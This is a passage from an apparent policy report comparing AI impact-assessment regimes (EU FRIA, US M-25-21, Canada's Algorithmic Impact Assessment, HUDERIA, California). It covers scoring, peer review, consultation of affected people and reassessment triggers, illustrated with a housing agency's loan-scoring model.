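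- If the system covers only some clients, could it harm the others to be left out?
- What would happen if the department did not deploy the system?

The questionnaire records the name of the assistant deputy minister responsible for the programme, but has no place for an official to sign and accept the risk. Costs appear only as possible reasons for automating. Many questions need only a tick. An older version, with about 80 questions, took "at least 35 minutes" to complete, according to the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*. That is presumably the time needed to enter answers the team already has, because finding out whether a postcode acts as a proxy takes longer.

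South Korea's draft decree, which the ministry quotes, contains seven items. Six have counterparts elsewhere: affected groups, affected rights, social and economic effects, patterns of use, measures to prevent harm or compensate for losses, and a plan for improvements. The remaining item is a description of the indicators the assessors used and how they calculated the results. Neither Article 27 nor M-25-21 has an equivalent. The item is useful because an outsider cannot check a rating of "moderate" without knowing how the team arrived at it.

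### HUDERIA and the decision not to build

The Council of Europe's *Methodology for the Risk and Impact Assessment of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), known as HUDERIA, begins with the question of whether anyone should build or use the system at all. It grew out of a proposal by the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. It is voluntary guidance, separate from the Council's AI convention. Besides human rights, it covers democracy and the rule of law, which a system may affect without affecting any identifiable person.

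HUDERIA has four elements: an analysis of the context, engagement with interested parties, a detailed assessment of risks and impacts, and a mitigation plan. Users may reorder them or adopt only some. In the context analysis, a team collects risk factors from the field in which the system will operate, the system's design and development, and the way the organisation will deploy it. The team then maps possible impacts and carries out a triage. The Council of Europe's *HUDERIA Model* (2026) reports that supporting material for the context analysis was approved in February 2026.

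The process can end at triage for two reasons. The team may find that the system is unlikely to have any significant impact and so needs no further assessment, or that it is incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law and so nobody should deploy it. The Council provides "zero questions" to help the team decide. They cover whether existing technology or procedures would solve the problem better, whether the available data are good enough, and whether the organisation has the people and money to manage the risks. The team can return to these questions when it draws up the mitigation plan, when it will know more.

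A zero question would make the housing agency compare the model with hiring two more caseworkers, which might well be the better option for a small programme. Article 27 would not prompt that comparison.

HUDERIA does not set a threshold for rejecting a system. The Council of Europe leaves the method of weighing benefits against risks to public authorities or, where applicable, to the project team. A team that has spent a year on a system may therefore be the one that decides whether it should exist. The zero questions are good, but they would work better if someone outside the project answered them.

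### When to assess

Canada requires departments to assess a system twice. They complete the questionnaire at the beginning of the design phase and again before the system goes into production, to check that the results match what they built. The wording of many questions changes between the two rounds. For example, at the design stage a department states whether it will test the system's performance for clients with different disabilities. At the implementation stage it states whether it has done so and what differences it found, so readers can check whether it followed through.

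The EU and US rules require only that the assessment be finished before first use or deployment. South Korea's Act sets a similar deadline, although Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) describes it as slightly earlier, before a company incorporates the AI into its product. An agency could meet the EU deadline by completing its FRIA the day before launch, but by then it would have signed the contract, trained the caseworkers and announced the new service, so it would be reluctant to change much.

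The timing of an assessment strongly affects what it can change. Before the housing agency invites bids, it can still decide against automation, require bidders to provide test results for people without bank loans, or reserve the right to change the model. But it knows little about the system because it has not chosen one yet. Just before launch, the agency has a model and test results to examine. It can still move the cut-off, give caseworkers more time for each file or delay the start, but the vendor's training data and the contract terms are mostly fixed.

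The Council of Europe ranks the possible responses to harm from most to least preferred: avoid it, reduce it, restore people to their previous position, or compensate them. Early in a system's life, only avoiding and reducing are relevant, since there is nobody to restore or compensate. After launch, some harm may already have happened, and an organisation may need several responses at once, for example when it repairs the damage to one person while protecting others from the same error.

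For a system of any consequence, two rounds of assessment seem clearly better than one, because assessors have too little information early on, and by the time they have more, there is too little freedom to change the system. The extra work is modest if the second round updates the first. An organisation that buys its software has to interpret "the beginning of the design phase" differently. The vendor designed its model long before the housing agency had heard of it, so for the agency the equivalent point is just before it writes the tender.

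### The team and its reviewers

No one person in a department knows enough to do the assessment alone. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat recommends a multidisciplinary team with knowledge of the clients, the business process, the data and the system's design. Departments must consult their lawyers from the concept stage, before they develop or buy anything. Lawyers can check, for example, whether trade secrets would stop the department from testing a vendor's system. The privacy office should confirm that the project needs the personal information it collects. Specialists in diversity and inclusion help assess effects that differ by gender, age, disability and other characteristics.

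Most members of such a team still want the project to succeed, or work for someone who does. Independent review is meant to correct for this, and the three regimes differ widely in their approach to it.

Article 27 does not require an independent reviewer. In the US, Vought requires one from within the agency who did not take part in development. The reviewer identifies concerns and gaps, and the agency must include any comments in the assessment and show them to the official who accepts the risk, so that official cannot later claim ignorance of a warning. But the reviewer and the project team have the same employer and may well share a boss, so this review is useful but less independent than one from outside the agency.

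Canada goes further by making peer review compulsory for systems at the upper three of four impact levels, according to the government's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*. Departments need at least one expert for levels 2 and 3. For level 4 they need at least two experts, who must produce at least two independent reports. Reviewers should have five years of relevant experience or, at the department's discretion, an equivalent mix of education and experience. They can come from another government body, a university, a civil society organisation or a private company.

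Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, such as earlier work on the system or a personal connection. The guide also advises against reciprocal reviews, in which two departments check each other's work, because each has a reason to be lenient. Payment for the review also counts as a possible conflict, which is awkward because the department chooses the experts and may pay them. The guide's solution is to document the payment, keep it fair and, where possible, send it to the reviewer's institution.

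Reviewers first compare the questionnaire answers with the evidence and confirm the impact level, on which many other requirements depend. If they find errors that call for a new version, they should pause the review until the department has dealt with them. They then examine the data, fairness, privacy, security, the model and the plans for running the system. They need not reproduce the department's test results, so a review could miss a mistake in the tests. The guide suggests allowing one to three months for the review and starting when the system is nearly finished but the department still has time to fix any problems reviewers find.

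Canadian reviewers cannot block a launch. The department may reject their recommendations if it gives its reasons, and its response goes with their report to the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme. The main check on the department is publicity, because it must publish the report or a plain-language summary before the system goes into production.

The housing agency is too small to employ an independent reviewer, so it asks a statistician at a nearby university. She notices that the team tested the model only on applications from the agency's website. About a third of applications arrive on paper, many with the help of a debt-advice charity, and nobody had typed those into the test file. The team had used the data that were easiest to get, as people inside a project often do, and had not concealed anything.

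### Affected people

Involving affected people is mostly optional. According to Recital 96 of the EU AI Act, deployers "could involve" representatives of affected groups, independent experts and civil society organisations, where appropriate and particularly in the public sector, but Article 27 does not require this. US agencies must give end users and the public a way to submit feedback, "where appropriate", and use it in their decisions about the system. The Korean ministry recommends outside experts for difficult scenarios and tells companies to take account of any feedback from interested parties, but does not require them to seek it.

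Canada does not compel departments to consult affected people either, but those that don't must explain why. In the Government of Canada's questionnaire, departments must state whether they consulted the clients whom the system will affect most and, separately, those whom it will affect adversely. If they did, they also record at what stage they did so, what concerns people raised and how the department dealt with those concerns.

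HUDERIA has the most detailed procedure, in five steps. A team identifies the people with a stake in the system, reflects on its own position, sets objectives, picks a method and carries it out. The Council of Europe suggests giving particular attention to people who face disproportionate risk, are especially vulnerable to harm, or have little power to influence the system. In the second step, which is unusual, team members consider how their own background, education and income affect what they notice. At the housing agency, the team might spend ten minutes on this and usefully observe that all its members have a bank account, a salary and a working boiler.

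Participation matters partly for legitimacy. Interviewed by Kim in *‘영향받는 자’의 권리* ("The rights of 'affected persons'"), Jang Yeo-kyung, a director of a Korean digital-rights institute, argues that a human rights impact assessment can work only if affected people take part democratically. Jang also wants Korea's National Human Rights Commission involved, because the ministry in charge sees AI mainly from industry's point of view. Jang objects most to the Korean Act's exemption for hospitals and companies that use AI on other people. That exemption strengthens the argument for participation, since the assessor under the Act is often a vendor who never meets the patients or applicants.

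The Council of Europe acknowledges that teams have limited money and time for consultation, that isolated groups are hard to reach, and that some people lack internet access or the information they would need to take part. It proposes matching the effort to the risks found in the context analysis. That seems reasonable, but a team that has overlooked a risk will also underestimate how much consultation it needs.

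Participation can also be token. An organisation can hold a meeting after it has signed the contract, change nothing, and cite the meeting as evidence of support. The best protection is a record of when people spoke and what the organisation did in response, which the Canadian form requires. HUDERIA adds that a particular person or unit should be responsible for following up on agreed measures. Neither safeguard gives affected people a vote, so an organisation could still record their advice and ignore it.

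The Council of Europe expects participation to build trust and make systems more usable, but it cites no study for this. The stronger reason to involve affected people is probably the information they bring, which often takes little effort to obtain.

The housing agency invites six people it refused last year and an adviser from the charity to two evening meetings, and pays their fares. The guests talk mostly about delay, whereas the team had listed wrongful refusal as the main harm. People tend to apply in November, after their boiler has failed, and a request for more documents can leave them without heating for three weeks even if the agency eventually approves the loan. The team, which had treated such requests as a harmless alternative to approval or refusal, adds delay to its list of impacts.

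## How are impacts identified and rated?

After two evening meetings with refused applicants and a debt adviser, the housing agency's team has a longer list of possible harms. It still has to look for gaps in the list and decide which harms matter most. Organisations in different countries look for impacts in much the same ways but rate them very differently. Canada's federal government adds up points for the whole system, while a Catalan method for the FRIA rates the effect on each right separately, without adding the ratings together.

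### Finding the impacts

Assessors usually start from an existing list. ISO/IEC 42005 has a taxonomy of harms and benefits in an annex. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's questionnaire covers rights and freedoms, equality, dignity, privacy and autonomy, health and well-being, economic interests and the environment. Assessors can therefore use it to record humiliating treatment, which is hard to record under the South Korean guideline. A list helps a team think beyond the harms it has already encountered, but it can't supply local detail. For example, the agency can record three weeks without heating under "health and well-being", but nobody would have worked out from that heading that a request for more documents could cause it.

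European assessors more often start from a list of rights, usually the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights. *Model FRIA (Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment)* (Mantelero, Guzmán et al., 2025) provides a template that the Catalan Data Protection Authority developed and tried out on real systems. Assessors note which rights the system may affect, which courts and rights bodies matter most in that field, and what these have decided. They can then use those decisions to judge what counts as a violation. Some harms, however, fit no right well. The Charter's right to have one's affairs handled within a reasonable time, for example, is worded to cover only the EU's own institutions, so the housing agency would have to record delay under another heading, such as the right to social and housing assistance.

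Failures and misuse need separate thought, and ISO/IEC 42005 covers them in their own clause. For each step in the process, a team can ask what would happen if it went wrong or if staff used its output for something else. At the housing agency, a faulty update could lower every score by ten points, or the debt-collection office could start using the scores to decide which borrowers to pursue first.

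A system can also do harm while working as designed, and whether that harm is justified depends on the setting, as with AI video surveillance in a high-crime district. Mantelero and colleagues therefore think no questionnaire can cover every use, and they offer theirs as a starting point to which assessors add their own questions.

Averages can hide differences between groups, so assessors need to examine each impact group by group. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI* (2022), the proposal behind HUDERIA, has assessors consider whether any group's characteristics make it more exposed to a given impact, and by how much. They also consider how long the effects could last and whether they could extend to people's children. In the loan case they could, because a roof that leaks for several winters reduces the value of the house the children inherit.

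Finally, the team needs a baseline, because an impact is a difference from what would have happened otherwise. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments and Accountability* (Metcalf, Moss and colleagues, 2021), which compares impact assessment across several fields, points out that this makes the work partly a thought experiment. An environmental assessor compares a river's expected pollution with what it would have been without the project. The housing agency's baseline is the decisions of its caseworkers, who had a backlog and probably some biases. If they refused pensioners without a credit history as often as the model would, the model has not made things worse for these pensioners, but they are still being harmed.

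### Severity and likelihood

The EU AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and most rating methods use some version of these two dimensions. Severity usually has three parts:

- **Gravity** is how bad the harm is for a person who suffers it.
- **Scope** is how many people suffer it.
- **Reversibility** is how far, and how easily, they can get back to where they were.

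Likelihood is the chance that the harm will happen. Some methods count the number of people affected towards severity and others count it towards likelihood, so a "high" severity rating from one method may not match a "high" from another.

An impact can rate high on one part and low on another. Delay at the housing agency affects many applicants and usually ends when the boiler is working again, though an illness caught in the meantime may last longer. Wrongful refusal affects fewer people but is more serious, and some of them will never get the repair done.

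Assessors need different evidence to rate likelihood and severity. Mantelero and colleagues would estimate likelihood from comparable past cases, simulations and scenarios of use. Rating severity depends more on legal analysis. Courts usually consider the intensity, consequences and duration of an interference with a right.

### Canada's points system

In Canada's questionnaire each scored answer carries a fixed number of points. In the public code for the tool, Government of Canada's *aia eia js*, an example question gives 3 points for "yes" and none for "no". Officials set a question's points according to how significant they thought it was relative to the others, as Montreal AI Ethics Institute's *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* explains. The current maximums are:

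| Area | Questions | Maximum points |
|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 |
| System | 9 | 17 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 |
| Data | 16 | 55 |
| **All risk questions** | **65** | **169** |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 |
| De-risking and mitigation measures | 37 | 67 |
| **All mitigation questions** | **41** | **77** |

The risk points add up to the raw impact score. Mitigation points reduce this score only if a department earns at least 80% of them, or 62 of the 77 available. The department then deducts a flat 15% from its raw score.

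The result, as a percentage, determines the impact level. Level I is 0% to 25%, Level II is 26% to 50%, Level III is 51% to 75% and Level IV is 76% to 100%. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat does not state which total the percentage is based on, but it must be the maximum raw score of 169 for the scale to reach 100%.

Suppose a Canadian federal department ran the repair-loan programme and its model had a raw score of 92. That is 54% of 169, so the model is at Level III. It stays there with 61 mitigation points, but a 62nd cuts the score by 15% to 78.2, or 46%, which moves the model down to Level II. The level determines which safeguards the department must adopt, so a single mitigation point could reduce its duties.

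The discount lowers the impact level only if the raw score is close enough to a boundary. It moves scores of 44 to 49 from Level II to Level I, 87 to 99 from Level III to Level II, and 129 to 149 from Level IV to Level III. For a few scores next to these ranges, the level depends on how the tool rounds. For example, a raw score of 150 comes to 75.4% after the discount, which is between the stated top of Level III and the stated bottom of Level IV.

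These ranges are very uneven. The discount can lower the level for about half of the scores in Level IV but only about one in seven in Level II, because 15% of a higher score is more points. One could defend favouring the riskiest systems because they benefit most from good safeguards, so departments should have a stronger reason to adopt them there. But the 15% is not an estimate of how much harm the safeguards prevent, which may differ greatly between two systems with the same discount.

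The all-or-nothing threshold is also odd. A department with 61 mitigation points gets no discount, and one with more than 62 gets the same discount as one with exactly 62. A department could earn the discount with no points for consultation, because the other mitigation questions are worth up to 67 points. Mantelero criticised the 80% and 15% figures in an older version of the tool, which had a maximum raw score of 126. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat has since added questions but kept both figures.

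### When the answer is unknown

Departments that do not know the answer to a question must "select the lowest score option". This is cautious for mitigation questions, because a department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. For risk questions, however, it can understate the risk. A team that has never checked whether postcodes act as a proxy for ethnicity gets the same low score on that question as a team that has checked and found that they don't.

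In the loan case, unknown answers could easily change the level. If the true answers added ten risk points, the raw score would be 102 rather than 92. The discount would reduce this to 86.7, or 51%, so the model should have stayed at Level III.

There is a reasonable case for the instruction at the design stage, when a team knows little. If every unknown answer scored the maximum, nearly all new projects might start at Level III or IV, and the levels would no longer distinguish between them. But the instruction also applies in the second round, just before production, when it is much harder to justify because the department should know more. Giving unknown risk answers the highest score in that round would be better, and would also give departments a reason to find out.

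### Rating each right separately

Mantelero's method uses words instead of points. Assessors rate the possible harm to one right on four scales, each with four levels. The template defines them roughly as follows:

| Level | Probability | Exposure | Gravity | Effort to overcome the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Unlikely or very unlikely | Few or very few of the identified population | Minor | No real problem, such as time spent correcting information |
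| Medium | May occur | Some | Significant | A few difficulties, such as extra costs or stress |
| High | Likely | Most | Serious | Serious difficulties, such as financial loss, damage to property or worse health |
| Very high | Very likely | Almost all | Serious or even irreversible | Impossible to overcome, such as long-term illness or death |

The assessors then use one grid to combine probability and exposure into likelihood, and another to combine gravity and effort into severity. A third grid combines likelihood and severity into the overall impact on that right. Mantelero and colleagues prefer four levels to three or five partly because assessors are then less inclined to settle on the middle.

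The housing agency could apply this to the right not to be discriminated against, which covers age under the Charter. Suppose the team runs the model on 2,000 loans that caseworkers approved before the agency bought it. Of these, 120 went to people over 65 who had never borrowed from a bank. The model puts 80 of the 120 below the cut-off, although nearly all of the 80 repaid.

The team rates the probability of harm as high rather than "very high" because caseworkers will still see these applications and may approve some of them. Exposure is also high, because the model underrates two-thirds of the group, so the likelihood is high. Gravity is high because an older person could spend the winter without heating, and effort is high because the result may be worse health or damage to the house, so the severity is high. With likelihood and severity both high, the overall impact on this right can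 hardly be less than high.

The team repeats this for privacy, housing assistance and every other right on its list, but does not calculate a total. Mantelero and colleagues argue that fundamental rights law rules out a total because a small effect on one right cannot compensate for a large effect on another. For example, a system with little effect on data protection and a severe effect on freedom of expression does not have a "medium" impact overall.

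One right can still outweigh another, but only through a separate legal balancing test after the team has rated the impact on both. In one of the Catalan cases, a university platform that analysed students' learning had some effect on privacy, and the assessors accepted this because the platform benefited education. The balancing does not change the privacy rating, so readers can still see how much the platform affected students' privacy.

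Polytechnic University of Turin's *FRIA model* (2025) reports trials in education, worker management, healthcare and welfare services. People with suitable experience could finish a first round of rating, mitigation and re-rating in two or three meetings of three hours each. Mantelero and colleagues conclude that a well-designed FRIA is not an excessive burden. However, the participants could discuss their draft with a FRIA expert and with specialists from the project's other organisations, so a small agency working alone would probably need longer. The meetings also do not include the time needed to run a model on 2,000 old loans.

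### Adding, precision and small groups

A total score can hide a serious harm when most of the other answers are harmless. In Canada's questionnaire, the areas for the decision and its impact are together worth 60 points. A system with the worst possible answers in both, and no points anywhere else, would score 36% and reach only Level II. Real systems are unlikely to score this way, since one that can do grave harm usually also uses sensitive data or complex algorithms. But the weighting is still strange, because the questions about data are worth up to 55 points, more than the 52 for the questions about effects on people and the environment.

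The total is easiest to defend as a way to sort systems into four groups, so that the government can require more safeguards for some than for others. Two departments that give the same answers always get the same level, which a panel of experts cannot guarantee. That consistency seems a good enough reason to use points for sorting. But it does not justify using them to decide whether a system should go ahead, because an official cannot tell from "54%" who may be harmed or how.

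Percentages also look more exact than they are. A raw score of 92 depends on dozens of judgements by the department and on weights based on officials' earlier judgements. The World Privacy Forum (2024), a research group, warns that people can misread scores from such tools, and reports that the team in charge of the Canadian tool calls it a work in progress.

Verbal ratings avoid false precision but are vaguer. The difference between "significant" and "serious" harm matters a great deal in Mantelero's method, and two sensible people could easily draw the line in different places. His method also combines unlike things, though on a smaller scale, since gravity and effort go into one rating. A team that has rated a dozen rights must still decide what to do about them all. Mantelero deliberately provides no formula for this, because his method relies on expert judgement. *A Guide to Fundamental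 Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)* (2025), by the European civil-society organisation ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, similarly warns that reducing the FRIA to a simple checklist is tempting and "inherently dangerous".

Both methods have trouble with harm to small groups. In a points system, such harm may affect only a few answers, which count for little in a total of up to 169 points. Canada does ask how well the system performs for clients with different combinations of characteristics, so a careful team would notice the harm even if the score barely changed.

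Mantelero criticises rating scales with fixed headcounts because harm to a small group can never count as widespread under them. His exposure scale is better because it uses a share of the people whom the system may affect, but the result then depends on whom the team counts. The 80 underrated pensioners are two-thirds of the older borrowers without a credit history, which makes exposure high, but they are only 4% of all 2,000 borrowers, which would make it low. It is probably best to rate each vulnerable group separately and to record which population the team used, so that a reviewer can challenge that choice.

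### Who decides what counts as an impact

Metcalf and colleagues question the assumption, made so far, that the team knows which effects to rate. They define a harm as what a person suffers, and an impact as a measurable substitute that organisations and their overseers have agreed to act on. They call impacts "co-constructed" because impacts emerge from negotiation between those who must answer for a system and those who judge it, but they do not mean that impacts are unreal.

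Environmental assessors, for example, measure pollutants in water or soil as a substitute for the harms that people experience, which are illness, spoiled crops and rivers they can no longer enjoy. A badly chosen substitute can itself allow harm. Regulators once permitted levels of lead exposure that turned out to affect children's cognition and behaviour.

An assessment that works from a list of rights can still miss serious harms. In 2018 Facebook and the consulting firm Business for Social Responsibility assessed Facebook's effect on human rights in Myanmar. Metcalf and colleagues found that the report followed international human rights guidelines faithfully. It identified effects on rights such as security, privacy and freedom of expression. Under security, it noted that Facebook might fail to find and remove accounts that spread hate speech or incited violence. But it mentioned genocide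 only twice and did not mention the refugee crisis, although 650,000 Rohingya had fled to Bangladesh and critics accused Facebook of playing a key role in the conflict.

The assessment had some use. After it and considerable public pressure, Facebook removed pages and accounts linked to Myanmar's military. Still, the example gives reason to doubt that a good enough list of rights will lead assessors to the worst harms.

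The choice of which impacts to measure also reflects who holds power. *Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* describes it as an ethical choice that puts some communities' concerns ahead of others. The people harmed most tend to have the least say in it. An organisation that judges its own assessment may come to define impacts to suit itself.

The number of weeks from application to finished repair would be closer to what applicants experience than the share of low scores in each group. Two groups with the same share of low scores can suffer very differently if one has savings and the other has none. The housing agency's analyst would naturally compare the shares, because those data are already in the system. The vendor's software does not record the number of weeks, so the agency would have to collect it.

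Every assessment needs substitute measures of some kind, because officials cannot compare thousands of leaking roofs one by one. Metcalf and colleagues accept this. They want the measures to stay as close as possible to actual harm, affected communities and several kinds of experts to help choose them, and an outside body to have the power to demand changes. These demands are sensible, although the third is about enforcement and would not by itself make a rating more accurate.

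Canadian critics complain that a scored yes-or-no form provides only shallow accountability, because a department can complete it without explaining how its system works. This is a fair criticism of the form, but it is less fair as a criticism of the whole Canadian process, since outside experts review the answers for all systems except those at the lowest impact level.

### Agreement between assessors and the use of AI

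A rating is of limited use if another competent team would have given a different one. Canada's formula standardizes the calculation, but teams can still disagree about the answers that go into it. Mantelero wants assessors to record how much the experts agreed. This would show readers which ratings are least certain. The Catalan trials cannot show whether separate teams would have reached the same ratings, because the experts discussed each case together, though doing so probably improved the ratings.

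An agency can check its ratings by having two people rate each impact separately before they compare notes. Suppose the housing agency's data analyst rates the gravity of a low score as medium because a caseworker reads the file afterwards, while the senior caseworker rates it as high because she knows how little time there is for each file in November. Averaging the two ratings would hide their disagreement about whether human review works, a question the team can investigate before launch.

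Software can do part of the assessment. *FRIA implementation model according to the AI Act* (Gatt, Caggiano and colleagues, 2024) turns legal principles into requirements and presents a prototype tool built to support and automate the assessment. Mantelero doubts that anyone can fully automate a FRIA, since it depends on context and expert judgement. The two positions are compatible if the tool gathers facts, applies the grids and flags missing answers, while people choose the ratings.

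Language models could also help by drafting the first list of possible harms. Given the vendor's documents, a good model would probably list wrongful refusal, age discrimination and leaks of financial data within a minute, and it might well include something the team had missed. But a fluent draft that looks complete could discourage people from looking further. The vendor's documents do not mention that a third of the agency's applications arrive on paper, so a list based only on those documents would probably not raise the question of whether anyone had tested the system on paper applications.

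## What triggers a reassessment?

The housing agency's assessment describes the loan model, the applicants and the caseworkers as they were shortly before launch, but they will all change. A reassessment trigger can be a fixed date, a change in the system or its surroundings, or an event such as a serious complaint. An organisation needs all three kinds because a fixed date prompts a check even when nobody has noticed a problem, a change can prompt a check before it does any harm, and an event may reveal a harm that the first assessment missed.

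The table compares the main rules. A notified body is an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to certify some high-risk systems in the EU.

| Rule | Fixed date | Change that counts | Who decides | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU: FRIA (AI Act, Article 27(2)) | None | Any of the six required elements has changed or is out of date | Deployer | Update of the information |
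| EU: conformity assessment (AI Act, Articles 3(23) and 43(4)) | Expiry of the certificate, if there is one | Unplanned change that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose | Provider, or the notified body that issued the certificate | New conformity assessment |
| EU: DPIA (GDPR, Article 35(11)) | None | Change in the risk from the processing | Organisation responsible for the processing | Review, where necessary |
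| US: M-25-21 | Agency chooses | Change that alters the AI's impact and makes earlier evaluations misleading | Agency | Reassessment under the agency's own procedure |
| Canada | Department chooses | Change in functionality or scope that could affect decisions | Department | New questionnaire |
| California | At least every three years | Change that adds or worsens negative impacts, or weakens safeguards | Business | Update within 45 days |

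### Fixed dates

California requires a business to review its risk assessment at least once every three years and update it where necessary, according to the law firm Kegler Brown. That is a long interval for software that a vendor may replace several times between reviews. Colorado's repealed law would have required an assessment every year, and another within 90 days of an intentional and substantial modification.

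Vought requires each US agency's impact assessment to contain its own schedule for periodic reassessment, along with the procedures and tests that follow a significant modification, but sets no interval. An agency can fit the schedule to the system, but it could also choose a very long interval. The independent reviewer is the main check on this.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires reviews "on a scheduled basis" and leaves the frequency to departments. The Secretariat's guidance on the questionnaire lists four reasons to review more often: high service volumes, a large number of clients, a fast-changing environment, and an impact level of III or IV. The mitigation discount can remove the last reason by lowering a system to Level II.

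The EU sets no review date for a FRIA or a DPIA. Under the AI Act's assessment rules, only certificates from notified bodies expire. They last up to five years for AI in regulated products and up to four for systems listed in Annex III, and the provider can extend them only after a re-assessment. But among Annex III systems, only biometric ones may need a notified body. For credit scoring, the provider checks its own compliance, so the loan model has no certificate to expire.

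The housing agency chooses to hold a review every September. By then it has data from the previous winter, when most people apply, and still has a few weeks to correct problems before the next winter.

### How the legal tests for a change differ

A system can change in an important way even if its software stays the same. Suppose the agency opens the loan scheme to landlords who let out a single flat. The model works as before, but the agency's assessment covers only people who live in the homes they repair. It does not mention the tenants, who will be cold if the agency wrongly refuses the landlord a loan.

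This would probably be a significant modification under M-25-21. Vought defines the term as an update to an AI application, or to the conditions or context of its use, that "meaningfully alters the AI's impact". The change must make earlier evaluations, training or documentation misleading to users, overseers or the people affected. An agency can apply this test quite easily by asking whether someone relying on the old assessment would now be wrong about how the system affects people.

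The EU AI Act sets more conditions for a substantial modification. The AI system itself must change after its release in a way that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and the change must either affect compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alter the intended purpose. Lending to landlords could count only as a change of intended purpose, which the Act defines by what the provider wrote in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. The agency has probably gone beyond that purpose if the vendor described a product for scoring owner-occupiers, but probably not if the vendor wrote "applicants for small loans".

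A change can also meet the EU test but not the US one. An update that broke the automatic logs would affect compliance with the AI Act without changing any applicant's score.

A substantial modification requires the provider to carry out a new conformity assessment. Separately, Article 27(2) requires the deployer to update the information in its FRIA if it "considers" that any of the six elements has changed or is no longer up to date. The elements are broad enough that even a new complaints procedure changes one of them. But the duty depends on the deployer's opinion, and there is no deadline for forming one, so "if any element has changed" would have been a better test. A court might expect an agency to draw obvious conclusions from the monitoring that Article 26 requires, although the wording leaves this uncertain.

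Article 35(11) of the GDPR sets a more objective test. An organisation must, where necessary, review whether its processing still matches the DPIA, at least when the risk changes. This applies whatever the cause of the change, including events outside the organisation. An EU agency would do well to review its DPIA and FRIA together, because a change in risk will usually make both out of date.

California counts a change as material only if it creates new negative impacts, makes known ones larger or more likely, or makes safeguards less effective, according to myctrl.tools' *7155(a)(3)*. This spares businesses the paperwork for real improvements, but they cannot know whether a change is an improvement until they have examined its effects. The 45-day deadline also runs from the date of the change, so a lender could use a worse model for six weeks before it has to update the assessment.

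The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* gives the most practical help, with examples of which changes count. These include an upgrade to the system's analytical capabilities, a different population of clients, and use for a related service. Regular maintenance, security patches and a simple move to another host do not count. The lists are for determining when a change brings a system from before April 2020 under the directive. But newer systems also need a new questionnaire after a significant modification, and the lists are the best available guide to which modifications are significant.

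The Canadian list clearly covers extending the loans to landlords. Retraining is harder to classify because it triggers a reassessment only if it significantly affects how the system works, and someone has to test the retrained model to determine that.

A change in the law can make an assessment outdated even if the system, its data and its users stay the same. For example, a court might rule that lenders may not use postcodes that stand in for ethnicity. The EU's definition of a substantial modification does not obviously cover legal changes, so an organisation should add them to its own list of triggers.

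### Planned changes and who judges them

Providers can avoid some new conformity assessments by planning changes in advance. For systems that keep learning after release, Article 43(4) exempts changes that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, points out that providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the initial assessment, but that the changes must stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

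A plan to "retrain periodically to maintain accuracy" would cover almost any update. A useful plan states which data the vendor will add, which tests it will run and how much the results may change, both overall and for each group. Suppose a retrained model wrongly puts twenty more pensioners below the cut-off but corrects twenty errors about younger applicants. Its overall accuracy is unchanged, so a plan that limited only overall accuracy would allow the update.

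The FRIA rules in Article 27(2) contain no such exemption for changes that the provider planned, so the housing agency may have to update its FRIA after a retraining even if the vendor needs no new conformity assessment.

If a notified body has certified a system, point 4.7 of Annex VII requires the provider to report any intended change that *could* affect compliance or the intended purpose. The notified body then decides whether the change needs a new conformity assessment or only a supplement to the certificate. This sets a low threshold for reporting a change and a higher one for repeating the assessment. The arrangement would suit credit scoring well, but the loan model's vendor judges its own changes.

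A deployer that substantially modifies a system becomes its new provider under Article 25 and must carry out the conformity assessment. The original provider must give the deployer technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing.

Schnurr describes a hypothetical retailer that buys a system to rank outside candidates for entry-level jobs. If its staff also use the system for internal promotions, feed it attendance data and add video analysis, they have probably made a substantial modification. It is less clear whether a modification is substantial if they only extend the system to all advertised jobs, retrain it on the last twelve months of applications, or adjust the weights and cut-off through the vendor's settings.

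The housing agency could probably move its cut-off without becoming a provider, because the vendor built that setting for customers to use. Feeding energy bills into the model would be much more likely to make it one. This rule could discourage an agency from correcting a fault itself, so its contract should require the vendor to fix faults.

The European Commission plans to issue guidelines on substantial modification, as listed in *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. The AI Office was still preparing them in June 2026. Schnurr recommends that they list which changes count as substantial modifications and which do not, as EU guidance on medical software already does.

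On 27 July 2026 the Commission published guidance on "substantial modification" under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers the security of digital products. The guidance is non-binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. That law's definition of the term has the same structure as the AI Act's. Schnurr reports that an earlier draft of the guidance distinguished routine updates from substantial ones by whether they introduced new risks or increased known ones. The same method could work for AI, but the security criteria would not, because a loan model can become less fair without becoming less secure.

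### A new model beneath the product

Many AI products depend on a general-purpose model from another company. Suppose the loan vendor uses one to read applicants' incomes from uploaded payslips and pension letters, and the supplier replaces it with a newer version. The new version reads most documents better but makes more mistakes with old, badly scanned pension letters. Some pensioners' scores fall as a result, even though the vendor hasn't changed its scoring formula.

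Schnurr thinks such a replacement could be a substantial modification, depending on whether the initial conformity assessment anticipated it. In Canada, it would probably count as an upgrade to analytical capabilities. In the US, the agency would have to determine whether the new version had changed the system's impact.

The EU also has a numerical test for whether a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that the indicative threshold is a modification that took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. The test is a poor guide to whether a high-risk system needs reassessment, because a small adjustment could change many loan decisions, and a vendor that switches to its supplier's next version has not modified a model.

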